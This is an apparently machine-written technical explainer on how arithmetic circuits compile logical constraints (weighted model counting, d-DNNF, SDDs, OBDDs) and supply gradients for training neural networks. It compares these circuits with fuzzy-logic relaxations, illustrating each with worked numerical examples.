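# Arithmetic circuits as the link between logical constraints and neural network outputs

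## Network outputs as probabilities and constraints as formulas

An arithmetic circuit is a graph that takes numbers at its leaves, adds or multiplies them at each inner node, and outputs a single number at the top. Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, the field that joins neural networks to logical reasoning, use these circuits to connect a network's outputs with a rule the outputs should obey. They write the rule as a logical formula and translate it into a circuit. Given the network's output probabilities, the circuit returns the probability that the rule holds. Sums and products have simple derivatives, so the circuit also shows whether each output should rise or fall to make the rule more likely to hold.

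The rules are often ordinary. A classifier should assign exactly one class to each image, a route planner should mark connected streets on a map, and an alarm should sound if and only if there is a burglary or an earthquake. A network trained only on examples can get most of its individual outputs right and still break such rules, because nothing in its training links one output to another.

A rule is either true or false, so it can't be used directly in gradient descent, the standard way of training a network. Gradient descent measures the network's error with a loss function, computes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If every output is rounded to true or false before the rule is checked, an output that rises from 0.30 to 0.45 still counts as false. The result stays the same and the slope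 is zero until the output crosses 0.5, when the result may flip suddenly. Because the slope is zero almost everywhere, gradient descent has no direction in which to move the parameters. Training needs a number that varies smoothly with the outputs, equals 1 when the rule certainly holds, and equals 0 when the outputs certainly break it. The probability that the rule holds has these properties. Fuzzy logic offers a number that takes less computation, but that number is guaranteed to match the rule's true value only when every output is exactly 0 or 1.

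### Formulas and assignments

A propositional formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A literal is a variable or its negation, such as b or not b. Literals joined by "or" form a clause, and clauses joined by "and" form a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF). CNF suits a list of requirements that must all hold, because each requirement can be written as one or more clauses.

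Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a small CNF formula with three variables and two clauses:

(a or b) and (not b or c)

The clause "not b or c" means the same as "if b, then c". The whole formula is therefore true exactly when at least one of a and b is true and b is not true without c. An assignment sets each variable to true or false, and a satisfying assignment makes the formula true. The three variables have eight possible assignments, four of which satisfy this formula.

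The rule that a classifier should pick exactly one class takes more clauses. For three classes, one clause (x1 or x2 or x3) requires at least one class, and three clauses of the form (not x1 or not x2), one for each pair, prevent the classifier from picking two. For the ten digits, the same encoding gives 46 clauses.

### Outputs as weights

The last layer of a network produces raw scores, which can be any real numbers. Two functions commonly turn them into probabilities. The sigmoid maps a single score z to 1/(1 + e^−z), which lies between 0 and 1. It suits yes-or-no facts when several can be true at once. The softmax takes a group of scores, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities sum to 1. It suits a choice among alternatives, such as which digit an image shows. The discrete facts that the network predicts and the formula mentions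 are called concepts.

A sigmoid output p for a variable x gives the literal x weight p and the literal not x weight 1 − p. A softmax group needs one variable per alternative, and the formula must include clauses requiring exactly one of these variables to be true. The literal for each alternative gets that alternative's probability as its weight, and every negated literal gets weight 1. An assignment that picks the digit 7 then has a weight equal to the softmax probability of 7.

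Most systems compute the probability of a whole assignment by multiplying the separate outputs, assuming that they are independent given the input. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, illustrate the rule with two probabilities, 0.7 and 0.2, that a network receives as inputs. If these describe independent events, the probability of both is 0.14. They also point out that mapping a number into the range from 0 to 1 does not guarantee that it can be interpreted as a probability.

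### The weighted model count

The weighted model count (WMC) of a formula φ adds up the weights of its satisfying assignments, where the weight of an assignment is the product of the weights of its literals:

$$\mathrm{WMC}(\varphi; w) = \sum_{x \models \varphi} \; \prod_{\ell \in x} w(\ell)$$

Here x runs over the satisfying assignments, ℓ runs over the literals in each assignment, and w(ℓ) is the weight of ℓ. The name comes from logicians, who call a satisfying assignment a "model". If every weight is 1, the sum is the number of satisfying assignments.

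Maene and her or his colleagues' example becomes concrete with P(a) = 0.5, P(b) = 0.1 and P(c) = 0.25. The full enumeration has eight rows:

| a | b | c | a or b | not b or c | Weight | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 | yes |
| true | true | false | true | false | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.0375 | no |
| true | false | true | true | true | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125 | yes |
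| true | false | false | true | true | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.3375 | yes |
| false | true | true | true | true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 | yes |
| false | true | false | true | false | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.0375 | no |
| false | false | true | false | true | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125 | no |
| false | false | false | false | true | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.3375 | no |

The weights of the eight assignments sum to 1, and the weights of the four that satisfy the formula sum to 0.475. This is the probability that the formula would be satisfied if three biased coins set the values of a, b and c.

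When every output is exactly 0 or 1, the outputs correspond to a single assignment, and the WMC is 1 if that assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The WMC is a polynomial in the outputs, so it is differentiable everywhere. A stricter formula never has a higher WMC. For example, the clause (a or b) alone has probability 0.55, and adding (not b or c) lowers it to 0.475. Formulas with the same satisfying assignments always have the same WMC, however they are written. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define a training loss, the semantic loss, that is proportional to the negative logarithm of the WMC. They require that a stricter formula never get a lower loss, which implies that equivalent formulas get the same loss.

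Enumeration works only for small formulas. Each new variable doubles the table, so thirty variables need more than a billion rows. Exact counting is also #P-complete, and therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a formula has any satisfying assignment.

### Fuzzy logic, the cheaper relaxation

Fuzzy logic avoids the table. It gives each variable a degree of truth between 0 and 1, replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic on those degrees, and evaluates the formula as written, so the work grows only in proportion to the formula's length. Logicians developed fuzzy logic for vague statements such as "the water is hot", which can be partly true even when the temperature is known. Neurosymbolic systems usually use it instead because its operations need little computation and are mostly differentiable, as Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) explain in *From Statistical Relational to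 Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*.

Three versions are common. All compute "not x" as 1 − x, but they differ in how they compute "and" and "or". The last two columns below show the results for the example formula and for (b and c) or (not b and a). The two formulas are logically equivalent because both reduce to c when b is true and to a when b is false.

| Method | x and y | x or y | (a or b) and (not b or c) | (b and c) or (not b and a) |
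|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | xy | x + y − xy | 0.509 | 0.464 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| WMC | | | 0.475 | 0.475 |

Product logic comes closest to probability. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) describes it as the fuzzy logic that coincides with probability when all events are independent, and the example shows where that condition fails. On the CNF version, (a or b) gets 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55 and (not b or c) gets 0.9 + 0.25 − 0.225 = 0.925, which are both correct probabilities. Multiplying them to get 0.509 assumes the clauses are independent, but both depend on b. When b is true, the first clause holds and the second is less likely to, so they hold together less often than the product implies. On the other version, (b and c) gets 0.025 and (not b and a) gets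 0.45, which are also correct. The fuzzy "or" then subtracts 0.011 for the chance that both are true, although they can't be, since b cannot be true and false at once. Adding the two values gives the exact answer, 0.475.

Even an error of a few hundredths can matter, because training follows the gradient, which can have the wrong sign. When P(b) rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the true probability of the formula falls from 0.475 to 0.450. The product logic value also falls for the version with (b and c), from 0.464 to 0.430, but it rises slightly for the CNF version, from 0.509 to 0.510. A network trained on the CNF version would therefore start by raising P(b), which lowers the true probability.

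Gödel logic gives both versions of the formula the same value in the table only by coincidence. When a and c are 1 and b is 0.5, the formula is certain to hold, but Gödel logic gives 1 for the CNF version and 0.5 for the other. Even repeating a variable can change the result. Marra, Dumančić and colleagues compare b with (b and b) at a truth degree of 0.3. Product logic gives 0.3 for b and 0.09 for (b and b), while the probability is 0.3 for both.

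The choice of connectives also affects which inputs receive a gradient. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, note that Gödel's minimum and maximum give a nonzero derivative to at most one input per example. According to *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), a Łukasiewicz conjunction of n inputs has a nonzero slope only when the inputs sum to more than n − 1. Ten inputs must therefore average above 0.9 before training can improve them. Łukasiewicz disjunction can also reach its maximum too early. In another example from Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, three variables at 0.34 each make (A or B or C) fully true because their sum exceeds 1, but rounding makes every variable false and breaks the rule. The WMC of that disjunction is about 0.71, so training can still increase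 it.

Xu and colleagues ran into the problem when they wanted a fuzzy baseline for the exactly-one rule on images of handwritten digits. They tried two reasonable encodings of the rule. One evaluated to 1 whatever the network's outputs. The other stayed within 0.01 of 1, and they could not get a useful training signal from it by tuning.

Product logic did better in later experiments. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, implemented exact probability and fuzzy logic in the same software and trained networks to add two numbers given as images of digits. With four digits per number, exact probability reached a median accuracy of 91.76%, product logic 91.72%, Gödel logic 0.32% and Łukasiewicz logic 0%. On small Sudoku puzzles given as images, exact probability and product logic again scored almost the same, though product logic took about twice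 as long to train (115 seconds against 54). On larger additions, some product logic runs got stuck in poor solutions. The scores are probably close partly because every fuzzy logic agrees with ordinary logic when its inputs are 0 or 1, so the gap shrinks as a network's outputs approach those values. Product logic can therefore be a good substitute for exact probability, depending on the problem and how the formula is written.

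### Two uses of the probability

In one use of the method, the outputs have their own labels and the formula adds a further constraint. In the alarm example that Derkinderen and colleagues use throughout, a system has a camera and a seismic sensor, and separate outputs for burglary, earthquake and alarm. Labelled recordings train all three outputs in the usual way, and the network could learn from them without the formula. The formula, "alarm if and only if (burglary or earthquake)", adds a term to the loss that penalizes contradictory combinations of outputs. It can also apply to recordings without labels, since checking consistency requires no correct answer, which helps when labels are scarce.

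In the other use, the concepts have no labels, and the network must learn them from whether a formula about them is true. Suppose each recording is labeled only with whether an alarm was warranted. The system then computes the probability of an alarm from the other two outputs. If burglary has probability 0.3 and earthquake 0.2, the alarm has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Training on a recording labeled "no alarm" lowers both outputs, while training on one labeled "alarm" raises both. The "alarm" label doesn't show which of the two events took place, so the network has to infer that from many recordings together.

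The standard test of this second use is MNIST addition, in which the network is trained on pairs of images of handwritten digits, each pair labelled only with the sum of its digits. If the sum is 3, the formula allows four pairs: 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. An untrained network gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, so each pair has a probability of about 0.01 and the formula about 0.04. Training raises the formula's probability across thousands of sums, and because the same digit appears in many different sums, the network can learn to read single digits. The formula is necessary during training because it is the only link between the images and the labels, and it is still necessary afterwards to turn two digits into a sum.

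The circuits behind both uses predate them. In the early 2000s Adnan Darwiche compiled Bayesian networks, which describe how random variables depend on one another, into arithmetic circuits. He encoded each network as a Boolean formula with weighted literals, so that a probability query became a weighted model count. *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) recounts that researchers were already running backpropagation on these circuits then, to answer queries rather than to train models. In 2018 two systems put neural networks at the leaves. Semantic loss, from Xu and colleagues, applied the circuit to constraints on a network's outputs. DeepProbLog, from Robin Manhaeve and colleagues, built it into a logic programming language and introduced the MNIST addition task. Many other systems followed, and not all of them used probability. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet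 and De Raedt, 2025) classifies 26 systems, of which 13 keep the true-or-false meaning of formulas and 10 use a fuzzy one.

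## Compiling a formula into a circuit

A formula built from "and" and "or" already has the shape of a circuit. The obvious way to avoid listing every assignment is therefore to replace each "and" by a product and each "or" by a sum. For the running example, (a or b) and (not b or c), with P(a) = 0.5, P(b) = 0.1 and P(c) = 0.25, this gives

$$(0.5 + 0.1) \times (0.9 + 0.25) = 0.6 \times 1.15 = 0.69$$

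The correct probability is 0.475, and the factor 1.15 can't be a probability at all. Multiplying out the brackets shows where the excess comes from:

$$\underbrace{0.5 \times 0.9}_{a,\ \text{not } b} + \underbrace{0.1 \times 0.25}_{b,\ c} + \underbrace{0.1 \times 0.9}_{b,\ \text{not } b} + \underbrace{0.5 \times 0.25}_{a,\ c} = 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.09 + 0.125$$

The terms 0.45 and 0.025 already add up to 0.475. The term 0.09 belongs to an impossible case, in which b is both true and false. The term 0.125 covers the assignments in which a and c are both true, but the first two terms already include them. These assignments fall under "b and c" when b is true and under "a and not b" when b is false.

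Knowledge compilation translates the formula into an equivalent one in which neither error can occur. The translation may be slow, but it happens only once. *Top-Down Knowledge Compilation for Counting Modulo Theories* (2023) explains that the circuit depends only on the formula, so new weights don't require a new circuit. In training, the weights change with every image while the formula stays the same, so one compilation can serve millions of evaluations.

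### Decomposability, determinism and smoothness

Compilers produce circuits in negation normal form (NNF), in which "not" applies only to single variables. Repeatedly applying De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (x and y)" into "not x or not y", quickly brings any formula into this form. NNF alone doesn't make counting easier. The running formula is already in NNF and still gives 0.69.

A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of every "and" share no variables. If the variables are independent, two subcircuits with no variable in common are also independent, so multiplying their probabilities is correct. In the running formula, both inputs of the "and" contain b, which is why the product included "b and not b". Decomposability also makes it easy to find a satisfying assignment. Amarilli and Capelli (2024) explain in *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory* that a program can join a solution for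 one input to a solution for the other, because the two have no variable on which they could conflict.

A circuit is deterministic if at most one input of every "or" can be true at a time. Adding probabilities is correct for events that exclude each other, but a and b can both be true, and so can "not b" and c. Rewriting (a or b) as (b or (not b and a)), and the other clause in the same way, makes both sums correct. Multiplying the sums still gives the wrong result, the same 0.509 as product fuzzy logic, because both clauses contain b. A correct result also requires that the inputs of every "and" share no variables.

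A circuit is smooth if all inputs of every "or" mention the same variables. The formula (b and c) or (not b and a) is equivalent to the running example, decomposable and deterministic, and it gives the right probability, but it isn't smooth. If every literal has weight 1, the result should be the number of satisfying assignments, which is 4, but the circuit gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. For example, "b and c" covers two assignments, one with a true and one with a false, but is counted once because it doesn't mention a. Adding "and (a or not a)" to "b and c" and "and (c or not c)" to "not b and a" makes the circuit smooth, and the count becomes 2 + 2 = 4.

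The added piece for a variable x multiplies its branch by w(x) + w(not x). For a sigmoid output this is p + (1 − p) = 1, so a system can leave the piece out without changing the result. In a softmax group the negated literal has weight 1, so the two weights sum to 1 + p, but no added piece is needed. Changing a single variable of a valid choice always breaks the exactly-one rule, so a correct circuit can't leave any variable in the group unset. Smoothness matters when a system replaces sums with maxima to find the most probable satisfying assignment, because a missing variable should then contribute the larger of p and 1 − p. According to Darwiche, making a circuit smooth takes at most quadratic time.

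A circuit in NNF that is both deterministic and decomposable is a d-DNNF. Darwiche introduced the class in *On the tractable counting of theory models* and showed that a program can count the satisfying assignments of such a circuit in time proportional to its size. Amarilli and Capelli note that checking whether a single "or" in an arbitrary circuit is deterministic is coNP-hard. Compilers avoid the check by building circuits in a way that guarantees determinism.

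### Branching on a variable

The simplest guarantee comes from branching. The compiler picks a variable, works out what remains of the formula when the variable is true and when it is false, and joins the two cases with an "or". The cases exclude each other because one contains the variable and the other its negation. Branching on b compiles the running formula in one step:

1. If b is true, the clause (a or b) holds and drops out. The clause (not b or c) can now hold only through c, so c remains.
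2. If b is false, the clause (not b or c) holds and drops out, and a remains of (a or b).
3. Joining the cases gives (b and c) or (not b and a).

Replacing each "and" with a product and the "or" with a sum gives 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.475. The circuit has six connections, two into the "or" and two into each "and".

The choice of variable affects the size. Derkinderen (2023), in *Knowledge Compilation and Counting*, compiles the same formula under other variable names and branches on a instead. If a is true, (not b or c) remains and needs another branch, on b, which gives (not b) or (b and c). If a is false, b must be true and then c must be true as well. The result is

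(a and (not b or (b and c))) or (not a and (b and c))

The circuit gives the correct value, 0.5 × 0.925 + 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.475, but it has ten connections even when both branches share a single copy of (b and c). On a formula with thousands of variables, poor choices can make the circuit too large to fit in memory.

### Top-down compilers

Top-down compilers repeat this branching until nothing remains of the formula. They grew out of DPLL (named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), a search procedure from the early 1960s that decides whether a CNF formula has a satisfying assignment. DPLL stops at the first solution. An exhaustive version explores both values of every variable it branches on, and Huang and Darwiche (2007), in *The Language of Search*, showed that the record of such a search can be read as a circuit. At each stage the compiler takes the first of these steps that applies:

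1. If a clause has only one literal left, that literal must be true. The compiler joins it to the rest with an "and".
2. If the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, the compiler treats each group separately and joins the results with an "and".
3. If it has compiled the same group of clauses before, it connects to the existing circuit.
4. Otherwise it branches on a variable and joins the two cases with an "or".

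Splitting into groups saves the most work. Derkinderen gives an example with four clauses, shown here with the variables renamed: (u or not v), (not u or not x or v), (y or not z) and (not y or z or x). Together they link all five variables, but once x is true, the remaining clauses are (u or not v), (not u or v) and (y or not z). The clauses about u and v have two solutions and the clause about y and z has three, so this branch has 2 × 3 = 6 solutions. The compiler examines 4 + 4 = 8 combinations of values, instead of the 16 it would examine if it treated the four variables together. When x is false, the formula splits the same way into parts with three and two solutions, which gives another 6 and a total of 12.

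*A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows the benefit of storing earlier results. The formula requires exactly one of a and b to be true, together with (c or d or a) and (c or d or b). Only (c or d) remains to be satisfied, whether a is true and b false or the reverse, so the compiler builds the circuit for (c or d) once and uses it in both branches. In large formulas, the same remainder may appear in a great many branches.

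Existing tools differ mainly in how they choose the next variable. D4, which Lagniez and Marquis published in 2017, looks for small sets of variables whose removal splits the formula into parts of similar size. It also calls a satisfiability solver to discard branches with no solution. SharpSAT-TD first computes a tree-shaped decomposition of the formula, then uses it to guide the order of branching. Other top-down compilers include c2d and Dsharp.

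Xu, Yin and colleagues tested this approach on formulas from the 2025 Model Counting Competition, with a limit of 900 seconds and 32 GiB of memory. D4 compiled 76 of them on one processor core. Their own program splits the search space into cases, compiles these with separate copies of D4, and leaves the resulting circuits on the machines that built them. The cases don't overlap, so a single "or" over all the circuits is deterministic. With 128 cores, the program compiled 113 formulas. Some took longer than on one core, probably because the initial split forced D4 away from a good variable order. More hardware therefore helps somewhat, but formulas that branch too much remain impractical to compile.

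### Bottom-up compilers and vtrees

Bottom-up compilers build a small circuit for each clause and then conjoin these circuits one after another. This works only if the compiler can conjoin two circuits without losing determinism or decomposability. Simply placing an "and" above two circuits that share variables would bring back the error in the running example.

The sentential decision diagram (SDD), which Darwiche introduced in *SDD* (2011), solves this by making all circuits divide the variables in the same way. The division follows a vtree, a binary tree with one variable at each leaf. At each node of the vtree, an SDD lists a set of cases. Every case pairs a condition on the variables to the left (the prime) with a requirement on the variables to the right (the sub), and exactly one prime is true under any assignment. For the running formula, take a vtree with b on the left and a and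 c on the right:

| Circuit | If b is true | If b is false |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | true | a |
| not b or c | c | true |
| Both clauses conjoined | c | a |

To conjoin the clauses, the compiler pairs every case of one with every case of the other. It drops the pairs that combine "b" with "not b" because they are contradictory. In each remaining pair, it conjoins the requirements, so "true and c" becomes c and "a and true" becomes a. The result is again (b and c) or (not b and a). In larger circuits, the requirements are themselves SDDs, which the compiler conjoins in the same way further down the vtree.

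A prime can be more than a single literal. Derkinderen compiles (a and b) or (c and d) or (b and c) with a and b on the left of the vtree and c and d on the right. The left side needs only three cases. If b is false, the formula holds only if c and d are both true. If b is true and a is false, it holds only if c is true. If a and b are both true, it already holds.

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is an SDD whose vtree has a single variable on every left branch. It tests one variable at a time, always in the same order. OBDDs are much older than SDDs, and engineers have long used them to verify digital circuits.

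Bottom-up compilers accept formulas that are not in CNF, since they can combine circuits with "or" and "not" as well as "and". Darwiche reports that they usually need more memory than top-down compilers. Conjoining two circuits takes time polynomial in their sizes, but a long series of conjunctions can multiply the size at every step, and the intermediate circuits may be much larger than the final one.

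### Decision diagrams, SDDs and d-DNNF compared

*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares such representations by how compactly they express a formula and which operations they support in polynomial time. Every OBDD is an SDD and every SDD is a d-DNNF, so each step from OBDD to SDD to d-DNNF allows smaller circuits, but the looser structure makes them harder to combine.

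| | OBDD | SDD | d-DNNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches on | one variable at a time, in a fixed order | cases over the left side of a vtree | any cases that exclude each other |
| Smallest circuit | can be exponentially larger than an SDD | can be exponentially larger than a d-DNNF | the most compact of the three |
| Weighted model count | linear time once smooth | linear time once smooth | linear time once smooth |
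| Setting a variable to true or false | fast | fast | fast |
| Conjoining two circuits | fast if both use the same order | fast if both use the same vtree | no efficient general method unless P = NP |
| Negation | fast | fast | no efficient method known |
| Typical tools | CUDD | SDD library, miniC2D | D4, c2d, Dsharp |

The size comparison applies to d-DNNFs in general, but D4 and similar compilers produce only Decision-DNNFs, a subclass in which every "or" branches on a single variable. According to Darwiche, some formulas have small SDDs but only exponentially large Decision-DNNFs. Neither class is always more compact, so he doesn't rank them by size.

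The fast conjunction listed for SDDs in the table applies to SDDs that need not be canonical. Programs often keep SDDs in a canonical form, in which equivalent formulas with the same vtree always have identical circuits, so that they can detect equivalence immediately. *Parameterized Complexity Of Representing Models Of MSO Formulas* (2026) notes that requiring this form can make an SDD exponentially larger, which doesn't happen with OBDDs.

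In practice, d-DNNFs are often easier to obtain. *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) compared d-DNNFs, OBDDs and SDDs on formulas extended with conditions from other theories, such as arithmetic. Many more of the formulas compiled to d-DNNFs than to OBDDs or SDDs within the time limit, and they compiled much faster. Many neurosymbolic systems nevertheless use SDDs. An SDD makes sense for a system that builds its rules piece by piece or has to combine circuits later, for instance to multiply a constraint by a learned distribution. If a system only needs the probability of a single fixed formula, a d-DNNF from a top-down compiler is the better one to try first.

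### Why compilation can't always be fast

Weighted model counting is #P-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting the solutions a polynomial-time check accepts. Evaluating a finished d-DNNF is fast, so a compiler that always finished in polynomial time would provide such a method. It would also show that P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. No circuit type avoids this difficulty, because compilation only moves it from the many evaluations to the single translation.

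Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is trivial. Suppose every clause has two literals and no negations, as in (u or v) and (v or x). Setting every variable to true satisfies any such formula, but counting the solutions is #P-hard. Amarilli and Capelli add that even approximating the count within very large factors is NP-hard for these formulas.

For some families of formulas, even the smallest decomposable circuit is exponentially large, so no compiler could write it down, even with more computing time. A particular rule may still compile to a small circuit. The practical test is to run a compiler and check the size of the result, which determines how much computation every later evaluation takes. For example, exact compilers fail on the rules of a standard 9×9 Sudoku but handle rules over thousands of variables when those variables interact only locally.

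### Treewidth and variable order

Treewidth makes "interact only locally" precise. A formula can be represented as a graph with a point for every variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. The formula's treewidth measures how far this graph is from a tree. It is 1 for a tree, k for a k×k grid, and n − 1 if every pair of the graph's n points is connected. When the treewidth w is low, a compiler can split the formula into independent parts by fixing about w variables at a time. There are around 2^w ways to fix them, and the circuit may need a separate piece for each.

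Darwiche proved that a CNF formula with n variables and treewidth w has an SDD of size at most proportional to n × 2^w. With 100 variables, n × 2^w is 3,200 at a treewidth of 5 and over 100 billion at a treewidth of 30. The corresponding measure for OBDDs is pathwidth, which measures how far the formula is from a simple chain. Pathwidth is never lower than treewidth and can be higher. Amarilli and Capelli therefore list formulas of bounded treewidth as a case that SDDs handle efficiently and OBDDs do not.

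The size of a compiled circuit depends on the variable order or the vtree, so a small circuit may exist but be hard to find. For the formula (x1 and y1) or (x2 and y2) or … or (x10 and y10), an OBDD that tests each x directly before its partner y needs 20 decision nodes. An OBDD that tests all ten x variables first needs 2,046, because by the time it reaches y1 it must distinguish all 1,024 combinations of x values. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so compilers rely on rules of thumb. SDD tools can also rearrange the vtree during compilation and keep the changes that make the circuit smaller.

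### Encoding many-valued outputs

When a network chooses among several values, the clauses of the exactly-one rule connect every pair of variables representing those values. For the ten digits, this gives a treewidth of 9.

The treewidth bound is only an upper limit, however, and here it is far too pessimistic. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques*, compile all rules of the form "exactly l of k variables are true" by going through the variables in order and keeping track of how many have been true so far. If P(k, l) is the probability that exactly l of the first k variables are true, then

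$$P(k, l) = p_k \, P(k-1,\, l-1) + (1 - p_k)\, P(k-1,\, l)$$

Each P(k, l) is one node of the circuit. For the exactly-one constraint, l is only 0 or 1, so ten classes need about 20 nodes and a thousand classes need about 2,000.

The encoding matters more when a rule relates several outputs that can each take many values. In MNIST addition with N digits per number, a rule that lists every pair of numbers with the right sum may have up to 10^N entries. If the numbers are added column by column, only a carry of 0 or 1 passes from one column to the next. Each column then involves at most 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations, and the total work grows in proportion to N. Ledaguenel and colleagues recount that researchers first treated longer additions as requiring too much computation for exact methods and developed an approximation, before others showed that a different encoding made exact computation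 linear in the number of digits. A rule that fails to compile may therefore compile under a different encoding.

If an encoding introduces helper variables, such as the carry, the original variables must determine the value of every helper variable. Each solution of the original rule then corresponds to exactly one solution of the new formula, which preserves the count. The weighted model count also stays the same if both literals of every helper variable have weight 1.

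### Which constraints stay small

Ledaguenel and colleagues worked out how much computation several kinds of rule common in neurosymbolic research require. They distinguish computing the probability that a rule holds, which requires counting, from finding the most probable output that obeys the rule, which doesn't.

| Rule | Probability of the rule | Most probable valid output |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly, at most or at least l of k variables | polynomial | polynomial |
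| Class hierarchy in which each class has one parent | polynomial | polynomial |
| Class hierarchy in which a class can have several parents | #P-hard | polynomial |
| Class hierarchy with arbitrary exclusions between classes | #P-hard | NP-hard |
| Path through a directed graph without cycles | polynomial | polynomial |
| Path without repeated points in any directed graph | #P-hard | NP-hard |
| Pairing in which nobody has two partners | #P-hard | polynomial |

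A hierarchy consists of rules such as "every dog is an animal". If each class has a single parent, the graph of shared clauses is the hierarchy itself, a tree, so the treewidth is 1. The circuit becomes even simpler if every two classes without a common descendant exclude each other. A valid output is then either one class with all its ancestors or no class. ImageNet, a standard image dataset, has up to 1,860 classes when parent classes are included. A tree of that size would allow only 1,861 valid outputs, few enough to list.

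Allowing several parents in a hierarchy makes counting its valid outputs hard. Counting solutions is #P-hard for formulas made of clauses (u or v), where u always comes from one group of variables and v from another. Swapping true and false for every variable in v's group turns each clause into (u or not v), which is the hierarchy rule "if v, then u", and leaves the number of solutions unchanged. A fast way to count valid outputs for every hierarchy would therefore also count the solutions of the original formulas.

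Path constraints are harder to compile when the graph has cycles. In a graph without cycles, a compiler can process the connections in order and keep track only of the last point the path has reached. On a street grid where travel is possible in every direction, it must also ensure that the path never returns to an earlier point. The number of such paths between opposite corners rises from 184 on a 4×4 grid of points to more than 1.2 million on a 6×6 grid. Experiments with the semantic loss used 4×4 grids, which compile easily.

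In a later benchmark, the task is to find the minimum-weight route across 12×12 terrain maps from the game Warcraft II. To obtain a usable circuit, researchers using the benchmark allowed only paths of up to 29 connections, the longest in the training data. Ledaguenel and colleagues object that a correct route in the test data could be longer and so break this rule, and that the limit wouldn't make the circuit usable for larger grids.

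A task can be solved efficiently even when its constraint has no small decomposable circuit. For example, on a k×k grid of possible partners, the smallest decomposable circuit for "nobody has two partners" grows exponentially with k, but Edmonds' matching algorithm finds the most probable valid pairing in polynomial time without a circuit. A system that only corrects a network's predictions after training can therefore enforce this rule on large grids, but a loss function based on the rule's exact probability cannot.

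## Evaluating and differentiating the circuit on network outputs

For each training example, the network's outputs supply new values for the leaves of the compiled circuit. An upward pass through the circuit computes the probability of the formula, and a downward pass computes the derivative of that probability with respect to each leaf. Ordinary backpropagation then uses these derivatives to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each network parameter.

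### One training step

The running formula compiles to (b and c) or (not b and a). Suppose that for some image the network's raw scores, or logits, for a, b and c are 0, −2.20 and −1.10. The training step then goes as follows:

1. The sigmoid turns the logits into P(a) = 0.5, P(b) = 0.1 and P(c) = 0.25. These become the weights of the leaves a, b and c, and the leaf "not b" gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.
2. The upward pass multiplies at each "and" and adds at the "or". This gives 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and finally 0.025 + 0.45 = 0.475.
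3. The loss is −log 0.475 = 0.744. Its derivative with respect to the formula's probability is −1/0.475 = −2.105.
4. The downward pass starts with a derivative of 1 at the top. A sum passes its derivative on to every input unchanged, so both products also get 1. A product passes on its derivative times the values of the other inputs. The leaf b therefore gets 0.25, c gets 0.1, "not b" gets 0.5 and a gets 0.9.
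5. The leaves b and "not b" both depend on P(b), and the weight of "not b" falls as P(b) rises. The derivative for P(b) is therefore 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25.
6. Multiplying by −2.105 gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each output. Multiplying again by the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), gives the derivative with respect to each logit.

| Output | Probability | Derivative of the formula's probability | Derivative of the loss, by output | Derivative of the loss, by logit |
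|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1.895 | −0.474 |
| b | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.526 | 0.047 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.211 | −0.039 |

Gradient descent moves against the derivative of the loss, so it raises a and c and lowers b. If it could change the three logits directly, one step with a learning rate of 1 would move the outputs to 0.616, 0.096 and 0.257, and the formula's probability would rise from 0.475 to 0.582. In practice, gradient descent changes the network's parameters, each of which may affect all three outputs. If the last layer computes the logit of a as a weighted sum of features, the weight on a feature with value 0.5 gets a derivative of 0.5 × −0.474 = −0.237. Derivatives for earlier layers are computed as in any other network. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) point out in *DeepProbLog* that the logic and the network can be black boxes to each other, because backpropagation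 needs only the derivatives at the network's outputs to start.

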